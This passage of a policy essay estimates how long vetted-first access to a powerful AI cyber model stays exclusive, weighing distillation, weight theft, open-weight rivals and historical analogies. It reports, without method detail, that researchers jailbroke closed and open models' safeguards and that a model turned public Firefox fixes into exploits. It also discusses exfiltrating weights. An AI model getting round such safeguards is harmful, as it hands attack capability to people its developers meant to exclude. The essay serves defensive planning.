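Using a technology can expose it to capture. Britain lost an H2S radar three nights after the first raid that used one. CORONA is an exception, because it photographed the Soviet Union for years without giving Soviet engineers a camera to examine.

A closed AI model is similar to a satellite in this respect, because its customers never handle the weights. But rivals can still learn from its answers through distillation. A developer sends the stronger model, called the teacher, a large number of questions and records the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give those answers. If the teacher answered question $x_i$ with $y_i$, and $q(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the student would give the same answer, training tries to make

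$L = -\sum_i \log q(y_i \mid x_i)$

as small as possible. L would be zero if the student were certain to repeat every recorded answer. In practice, developers want the student to pick up patterns that also help with new questions.

Distillation doesn't directly reveal the teacher's weights or how its developer trained it. It saves money because good answers to hard problems are expensive to find. The teacher's developer may have paid for thousands of failed attempts before its model learned to solve a problem, while the student's developer pays only for the solution.

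Vetted-first access may keep the most dangerous answers from rival developers as well as from attackers, and rivals would then be less able to train their own models on those answers. The lags that Epoch AI and CAISI measured give only mixed evidence that this slows rivals. Vetted users could pass answers on, but a few hundred organisations are easier to monitor than millions of customers.

### When theft helps

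How much a thief gains from stolen secrets depends on how much work is left to do. After the war, a Soviet physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department found about 10,000 pages of intelligence reports in its safes, most of them classified American documents, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*. The Soviet Union still had to build an industry to use them. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019) reports that Soviet spies also obtained designs for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, but Soviet metallurgy wasn't good enough to reproduce it.

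Even the original maker can have trouble repeating its work. In the 1990s the US Navy began refurbishing its Trident warheads and couldn't reproduce a material code-named Fogbank, which it had used in the 1980s. The people who made it had left without recording how. Replacing it took more than a decade and $69 million. The Gillis found that stolen information helps most when the thief has only one or a few problems left to solve.

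The stolen EternalBlue file was itself a finished weapon, unlike the plans for Concorde. Model weights are closer to EternalBlue, because a thief who copies them needs enough chips to run the model but doesn't need to know how to train one. As with an open-weight model, the developer can't recall the copy or stop the thief from removing its safeguards. Repairing the flaws that a stolen model can find makes it less dangerous, but no single update disables the model the way Microsoft's update stopped EternalBlue.

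The best-known leak of model weights ended the vetted release of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly. Within weeks, volunteers had made versions that followed instructions, ran on smaller computers or handled images. Meta had sent each approved researcher a copy of the weights, whereas members of Project Glasswing can only use Mythos as a service. Someone who wanted the Mythos weights would have to break into the systems that store them or get help from an insider.

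The size of a large model gives its developer some protection. Kimi K3 is 2.8 terabytes, which would take about 62 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. If the developer limited suspicious outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the transfer would take about 260 days. That limit wouldn't stop an insider who could carry a storage drive out of the building. A foreign intelligence service that stole the model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might go on believing that only vetted users had it.

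### Commercial demand and central control

Horowitz observes that technologies with civilian buyers usually spread faster than purely military ones. In the nineteenth century, companies built dense railway networks to carry goods, so no army could keep the benefits of rail to itself for long. Stealth, by contrast, had no civilian market. GPS is a partial exception, because civilian demand alone didn't persuade the government to end Selective Availability.

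Demand for AI is very strong, but it affects access to services and weights differently. A company that charges for using a model loses revenue while it restricts the model to a few partners, so it has a reason to develop safeguards quickly and open the model to the public. But it also has a strong reason to keep the weights secret, because anyone who had them could compete with it. Commercial pressure can therefore shorten the public's wait to use a new model without shortening the wait for a downloadable one. Downloadable models come mainly from companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which choose to give their weights away.

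Governments can slow commercial release, but Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that a state can't fully control private AI experts and also get the most from them. Strict rules hold back the companies whose expertise the state needs, while loose rules let those companies sell the technology to the state's rivals. They expect fast technical progress to push governments towards looser rules and rivalry between states to push them towards tighter ones, so no arrangement satisfies governments for long. The American order that took Fable 5 away from the public in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks.

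A single operator can keep a capability exclusive for a long time if everyone has to go through its system, as the American military has done with its encrypted GPS signals. The military couldn't keep precise positioning exclusive, because differential GPS gave civilians another way to get it.

AI developers have the same kind of power over their closed models, as Anthropic showed when it switched off Fable. But each developer controls only its own models, so once customers can get the same capability from a competitor or by downloading a model, its restrictions keep very few people from having it, much as French satellites undermined the American limit on images of Israel.

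### Could the leaders pull further ahead?

Leads might lengthen if the best developers published less and used their own models to speed up their research. Leading laboratories now disclose less than they once did, although Dotterrer writes that they release detailed technical reports. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, training data and training method. Such secrecy should slow followers that rely on published work, but the short gap between o1-preview and R1 suggests that the delay may still be only months.

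AI-assisted research could have a much larger effect. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when it starts using a model that doubles its research speed. A year later, it has made two years' progress at the old pace. A follower still working at that pace would need another 18 months to get there, so the lead has tripled. But if the follower's own model doubles its speed at the same level of progress where the leader's speed doubled, the follower stays six months behind.

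The leader therefore gains most if followers can't get an equally useful research tool, which is a reason to keep its best model for internal use. Selling the model would give rivals some of the same speedup, and an open-weight equivalent would make it available to everyone. Even if the leader keeps the model to itself, a follower six months behind would still take six months to reach the level the leader had when its research sped up. The leader's faster research would therefore not extend vetted users' exclusive access to a capability that already exists, such as finding flaws as well as Mythos Preview did in April.

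### Is the nuclear comparison a fair one?

AI Frontiers gives three reasons why nuclear weapons are a poor model for controlling AI. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of splitting the atom is in weapons. AI also lacks an input that suppliers can withhold as effectively as enriched uranium or plutonium. Finally, a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even old ones change how other countries treat it, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves.

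Supporters of the comparison reply that chips might partly fill the role of uranium. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control computing hardware because it is tangible and comes from a few suppliers. Mauricio Baker thinks inspectors could check compliance with an AI treaty about as well as they have with nuclear ones, if they focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. But Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. They also see no nuclear parallel to releasing trained weights, which would let others use a model without the chips that trained it.

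Estimates of how long an advantage lasts depend on which part of nuclear history one uses. The American monopoly ended after four years because a skilled rival knew the bomb worked, had good spies and was willing to spend whatever it took. Those conditions mostly hold for AI, and an AI developer doesn't have to build a plutonium industry, so four years looks more like an upper limit than a typical figure. The 81 years without private nuclear weapons depended on control of fissile material, and no one has similar control over copies of an open-weight model.

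The objection that AI's value increases gradually as models improve is less convincing for cyberattacks. A model that always stops at step 20 of a 32-step attack is far less dangerous to the network's owner than one that sometimes finishes. Once a model can sometimes finish, its value again increases gradually as it becomes more reliable.

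## How long can vetted-first access to an AI capability be expected to last?

Vetted users can expect to keep a new cyber capability to themselves for roughly four to eight months, provided that rival developers also restrict their equally strong models. If even one rival doesn't, exclusive access could end much sooner. The four-to-eight-month estimate comes mainly from lags that evaluators measured in 2026. Exclusive use lasted far longer in the past cases, but that hardly changes the estimate.

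### The earliest of four events

Exclusive access ends as soon as a rival releases an equally capable model without the restriction, a developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model, someone steals or leaks the restricted model, or its holder opens access. Even a developer that keeps its weights perfectly secure can therefore lose exclusivity within a week if a competitor releases an equally capable model.

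Suppose that each event i has a constant monthly rate $\lambda_i$. The chance that none of them has happened after t months is

$S(t) = e^{-(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_n)\,t}$

and the expected length of the window is one divided by the sum of the rates:

$E(T) = \dfrac{1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_n}$

As an illustration, take a rate of 1/3 a month for an unrestricted rival, 1/7 for an open-weight model and 1/36 for theft. A rate of 1/3 means that the event would take three months on average if nothing else came first. Assume for now that the holder never opens access. The expected window is then

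$\dfrac{1}{1/3 + 1/7 + 1/36} \approx 2.0 \text{ months}$

This expected window is shorter than the average wait for any single event, because each event has some chance of coming early. If rivals restrict their models too, only the monthly rates of 1/7 and 1/36 remain, and the expected window is about 5.9 months.

| Illustrative assumptions | Expected window | Chance of lasting three months |
|---|---|---|
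| All three events possible | 2.0 months | 22% |
| One rival in four doesn't restrict its model | 3.9 months | 47% |
| All rivals restrict their models | 5.9 months | 60% |
| All rivals restrict, and theft is impossible | 7.0 months | 65% |
| All rivals restrict, and the holder opens access after six months | 3.8 months | 60% |

The second row treats the rate of 1/3 as four rivals with a rate of 1/12 each. It shows why restriction is harder to sustain as more companies become able to build such models, since one rival can end it by releasing its model to everyone, even if the other three are careful. Bernardi and colleagues raise the same problem about controlling the spread of AI in general.

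On these numbers, perfect security would add only about a month to the window. But the record of stolen models is too short to justify the assumed theft rate of 1/36. At a rate of 1/6, theft would cut the window from 5.9 months to 3.2.

It is also hard to say when a rival has released a model "without the restriction". OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview's cyber skills within 16 days, but the public version came with safeguards, so vetted users still had something the public lacked. Other safeguards may be too weak to count as a restriction. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that researchers at Far.ai, a nonprofit, got past the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. If a model as strong as Mythos had safeguards like those, its release would end the exclusive period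 for anyone who knew a working jailbreak, at least until the developer blocked that jailbreak.

### Why real lags don't follow a constant rate

At a constant rate of 1/7 per month, an equally capable open-weight model would have a 13% chance of appearing in the first month and a 14% chance of still not existing after 14 months. Both figures are too high. Developers need months to build and train a model, so an equal one is unlikely to appear in the first month unless its developer was already close. AISI measured lags of 4 to 7 months, a fairly narrow range, so a wait of more than a year would be surprising.

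If the open-weight model instead always arrives after exactly seven months, while rivals restrict their models and theft still occurs at a constant rate, the expected window rises only from 5.9 to 6.4 months. But the chance that it lasts three months rises from 60% to 92%, and the chance that it lasts a year falls from 13% to zero. Defenders could then rely on the first few months much more than under the constant-rate model.

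Fixed delays also change how the events combine. If an unrestricted rival always arrives after three months, an open-weight model that arrives after seven does not shorten the window. The expected length is then 2.9 months, almost 50% longer than the 2.0 months expected with constant rates.

The events are also not independent, though both versions of the calculation assume they are. Once people can buy access to a strong closed model, other developers can train on its answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. This was only a suggestion, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If it's right, one company's decision to open access makes the open-weight model arrive sooner and also shortens the window for the next capability.

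### What forecasters expected and what happened

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the first serious test of the published forecasts. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That would put the release around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

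A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic judged that open-weight developers had caught up, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. This difference could easily be due to chance.

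Anthropic isn't a neutral judge because it competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own tests gave a similar result. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's broader cyber index still put GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

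The window for Mythos Preview's April capabilities therefore lasted a little under five months on ExploitBench and was still open after more than six months on Epoch's index. ExploitBench is closer than Epoch's index to what the public versions of Mythos block, mainly exploit writing, but it covers flaws in only one browser engine.

| Source | Expectation | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
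| Anthropic, June 2026 | many other companies have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards | one open-weight model after less than 3 months, by Anthropic's own assessment |
| AISI, July 2026 | open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months | just under 5 months on ExploitBench, more than 6 on Epoch's index |
| Toner, 2025 | open equivalents follow after months or years | months |

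Anthropic's forecast hasn't failed as written, because it was about "many other AI companies" and the 6 to 12 months had only just begun to run out in December. But one other company with the capability is enough to end exclusive access. If ExploitBench is the right measure, a defender who took the forecast to mean at least six more months of safety would have been wrong by more than three months.

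AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models a "preparation time" for defenders. Its estimated range for that gap has been reasonably accurate so far. GLM-5.3 seems to have matched most of Mythos Preview's jump in capability within that range, which AISI had not been willing to predict. This is only one case, and the next jump may be harder to match.

Toner's adaptation buffer should be longer than the exclusive period because it starts when a capability is clearly forecast, but she didn't predict how long it would last for cyberattacks. She estimated that a capability takes a couple of years to run on high-end gaming chips, which can't be tested for Mythos Preview until 2028. Whether it runs on those chips may matter little by then, because attackers can already rent the computers they need.

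### How much of the window defenders can use

A fix protects people only after they install it, and an attacker can exploit the delay. Mozilla publishes the code for many Firefox fixes before it ships them to users, and an attacker can study a fix to work out which flaw it repairs. In October, Epoch AI's researchers showed that the AI model GLM-5.3 did this for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Each time, it built a webpage that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited it. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

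Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing, though the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including preparation. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a flaw that nobody had published, which Mozilla has since fixed. So $1,000 won't always be enough to break into a browser. But the result does mean that once an open-weight model is good enough, publishing a fix can put users at risk until they receive it.

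Suppose a fix takes three months to reach most computers after a flaw is found. In a window of 5.9 months, only flaws found in the first 2.9 months would be fixed in time. Cutting the repair time to one month would extend that period to 4.9 months, and this two-month gain is larger than the one the illustrative model gives for eliminating theft. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users faster. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week.

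How much harm follows when the window closes is a separate question. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin warned that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Lambert thought this exaggerated, because GLM-5.3's weights had been out for over a month, with little public sign of harm, before October's wave of serious flaws. A month or two is too short to show who is right, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not notice a break-in for months.

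### How much weight should history get?

The open-weight lag corresponds to the time past technologies took to become publicly available. The median for the six main past cases is about 5.5 years (66 months), while the midpoint of AISI's range for the open-weight lag is 5.5 months. One way to combine such different figures is to give more weight to the more precise one.

Suppose a new technology could easily differ from the historical median by a factor of 4 in either direction, while AISI's midpoint could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. The weight for history is then

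$w = \dfrac{1/(\ln 4)^2}{1/(\ln 4)^2 + 1/(\ln 1.5)^2} \approx 0.08$

The combined estimate L comes from a weighted average of the logarithms, which treats being twice as long and half as long as equal errors:

$\ln L = w \ln 66 + (1-w) \ln 5.5$

This gives an estimate of 6.7 months. Including the six historical cases lengthens it by about five weeks, although their median is twelve times the measured lag.

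The factors of 4 and 1.5 are judgements. If AISI's midpoint could be wrong by a factor of 3 rather than 1.5, the weight on the historical cases would rise to 39% and the estimate to 14 months. That view was defensible in July, before anyone knew whether open-weight developers could follow the jump to Mythos, but it is harder to defend after GLM-5.3. Even 8% may be too high, because the calculation assumes that the past cases measure the same kind of delay. Several of them depended on factories or scarce materials, which a person who downloads a finished model doesn't need.

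Six cases are too few to establish a typical duration to the month, but they can count against extreme claims. In all six, a second holder had the capability within about 5.1 years. If the true median were ten years, a random sample of six would produce that result less than 2% of the time. These six were not a random sample, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The evidence on AI also comes from few cases. AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months rests on two open-weight models, and Mythos Preview's release is only one example of a sudden jump.

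AI moves too fast for past durations to tell us much about how many months vetted-first access will last, so history gets little weight here. But faster progress doesn't always mean a shorter lag, since the leader may speed up as well as its followers. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both rose well above AISI's earlier trend for cyber ability. This left open-weight developers with more ground to cover in the same time. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

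History is a better guide to how advantages end than to when. Differential GPS, for example, gave civilians precise positions without the government's permission, and restricted AI models could face a similar workaround. Toner worries that new techniques could suddenly make models that are already freely available much better at hacking. There are early signs of this. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that in his company's tests, the software around a model, which selects code for it and points it towards likely weaknesses, made more difference than the choice of model. A better tool of this kind could end exclusive access without anyone releasing a new model, so the earliest-event calculation should include a rate for that event.

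### What would lengthen or shorten the window

Restraint by open-weight developers would lengthen the period of vetted-first access, but what they have tried so far has done little. Z.ai's two-week delay made up about a tenth of the 143 days before GLM-5.3's release. The model's safeguards added almost nothing, since Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks.

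In October Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyber material from the model's training data but keeping general programming skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures, but it still did better than the model it replaced. No outside evaluator had checked these figures. A developer that gives up about 10 percentage points on such a test may delay the next level of cyber capability by only one release.

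Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim would do little for vetted-first access, because Moonshot could still publish the weights of a model that equals Mythos without extending the frontier, and that would end the exclusive period for Mythos's level of capability.

Government rules could have a larger effect. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find flaws. The proposal was still open for public comment. The leading open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, so if the final rules cover model weights, they could remove the most likely cause of the window's end, though other developers might then release similar open-weight models.

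Toner favours modest delays of this kind, but she also suggests starting to prepare earlier, which doesn't require any rival's agreement. If people can forecast a capability three months before any model has it, and access is then exclusive for six months, defenders have nine months to prepare.

### Biology

There is no comparable estimate of the lag for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. AISI says its cyber results can't be used to draw conclusions about other capabilities. GLM-5.2's six-month lag in overall ability suggests that an open-weight model might match a closed one's biological knowledge after about half a year, but that is a guess, and knowledge is only part of what matters. Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network hundreds of times, but they would need slow, tightly controlled laboratory trials to find out whether a model helps a novice make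 a pathogen.

The past cases vary too much to show how long vetted-first access will last, with times to public availability ranging from 3.3 years to more than 81. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Model weights have no such bottleneck, but making a pathogen still takes equipment, materials and often made-to-order DNA, and sellers can check who is buying. An open-weight model might therefore end exclusive access to advice on making a pathogen without giving every user the ability to act on it.

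In 2025, Toner thought the adaptation buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun, because developers' tests showed that the capability was approaching. The defences she lists include screening DNA orders, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Most of these take years, whereas Mozilla can ship a Firefox fix within a week, so a six-month window would help much less in biology than in software. Open-weight models also have weak safeguards in biology. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models did.

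### Short windows and a lasting lead

All these estimates are for a single level of capability. If vetted users get a new level every three months and each stays exclusive for six months, they always have two levels that nobody else has, and this lead could continue for years.

GLM-5.3's results on ExploitBench show a lead of this kind. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview but scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, which vetted users had received in June. Mythos 5 had no lead on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in source code. It scored 83.8%, and GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%.

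Anthropic said in June that it hoped to help defenders gain a permanent advantage. Always getting new models first could give that advantage to a company such as Mozilla, which can search its code again with each model and send fixes to its users every week. It would do much less for a water company whose control software gets an update once a year.
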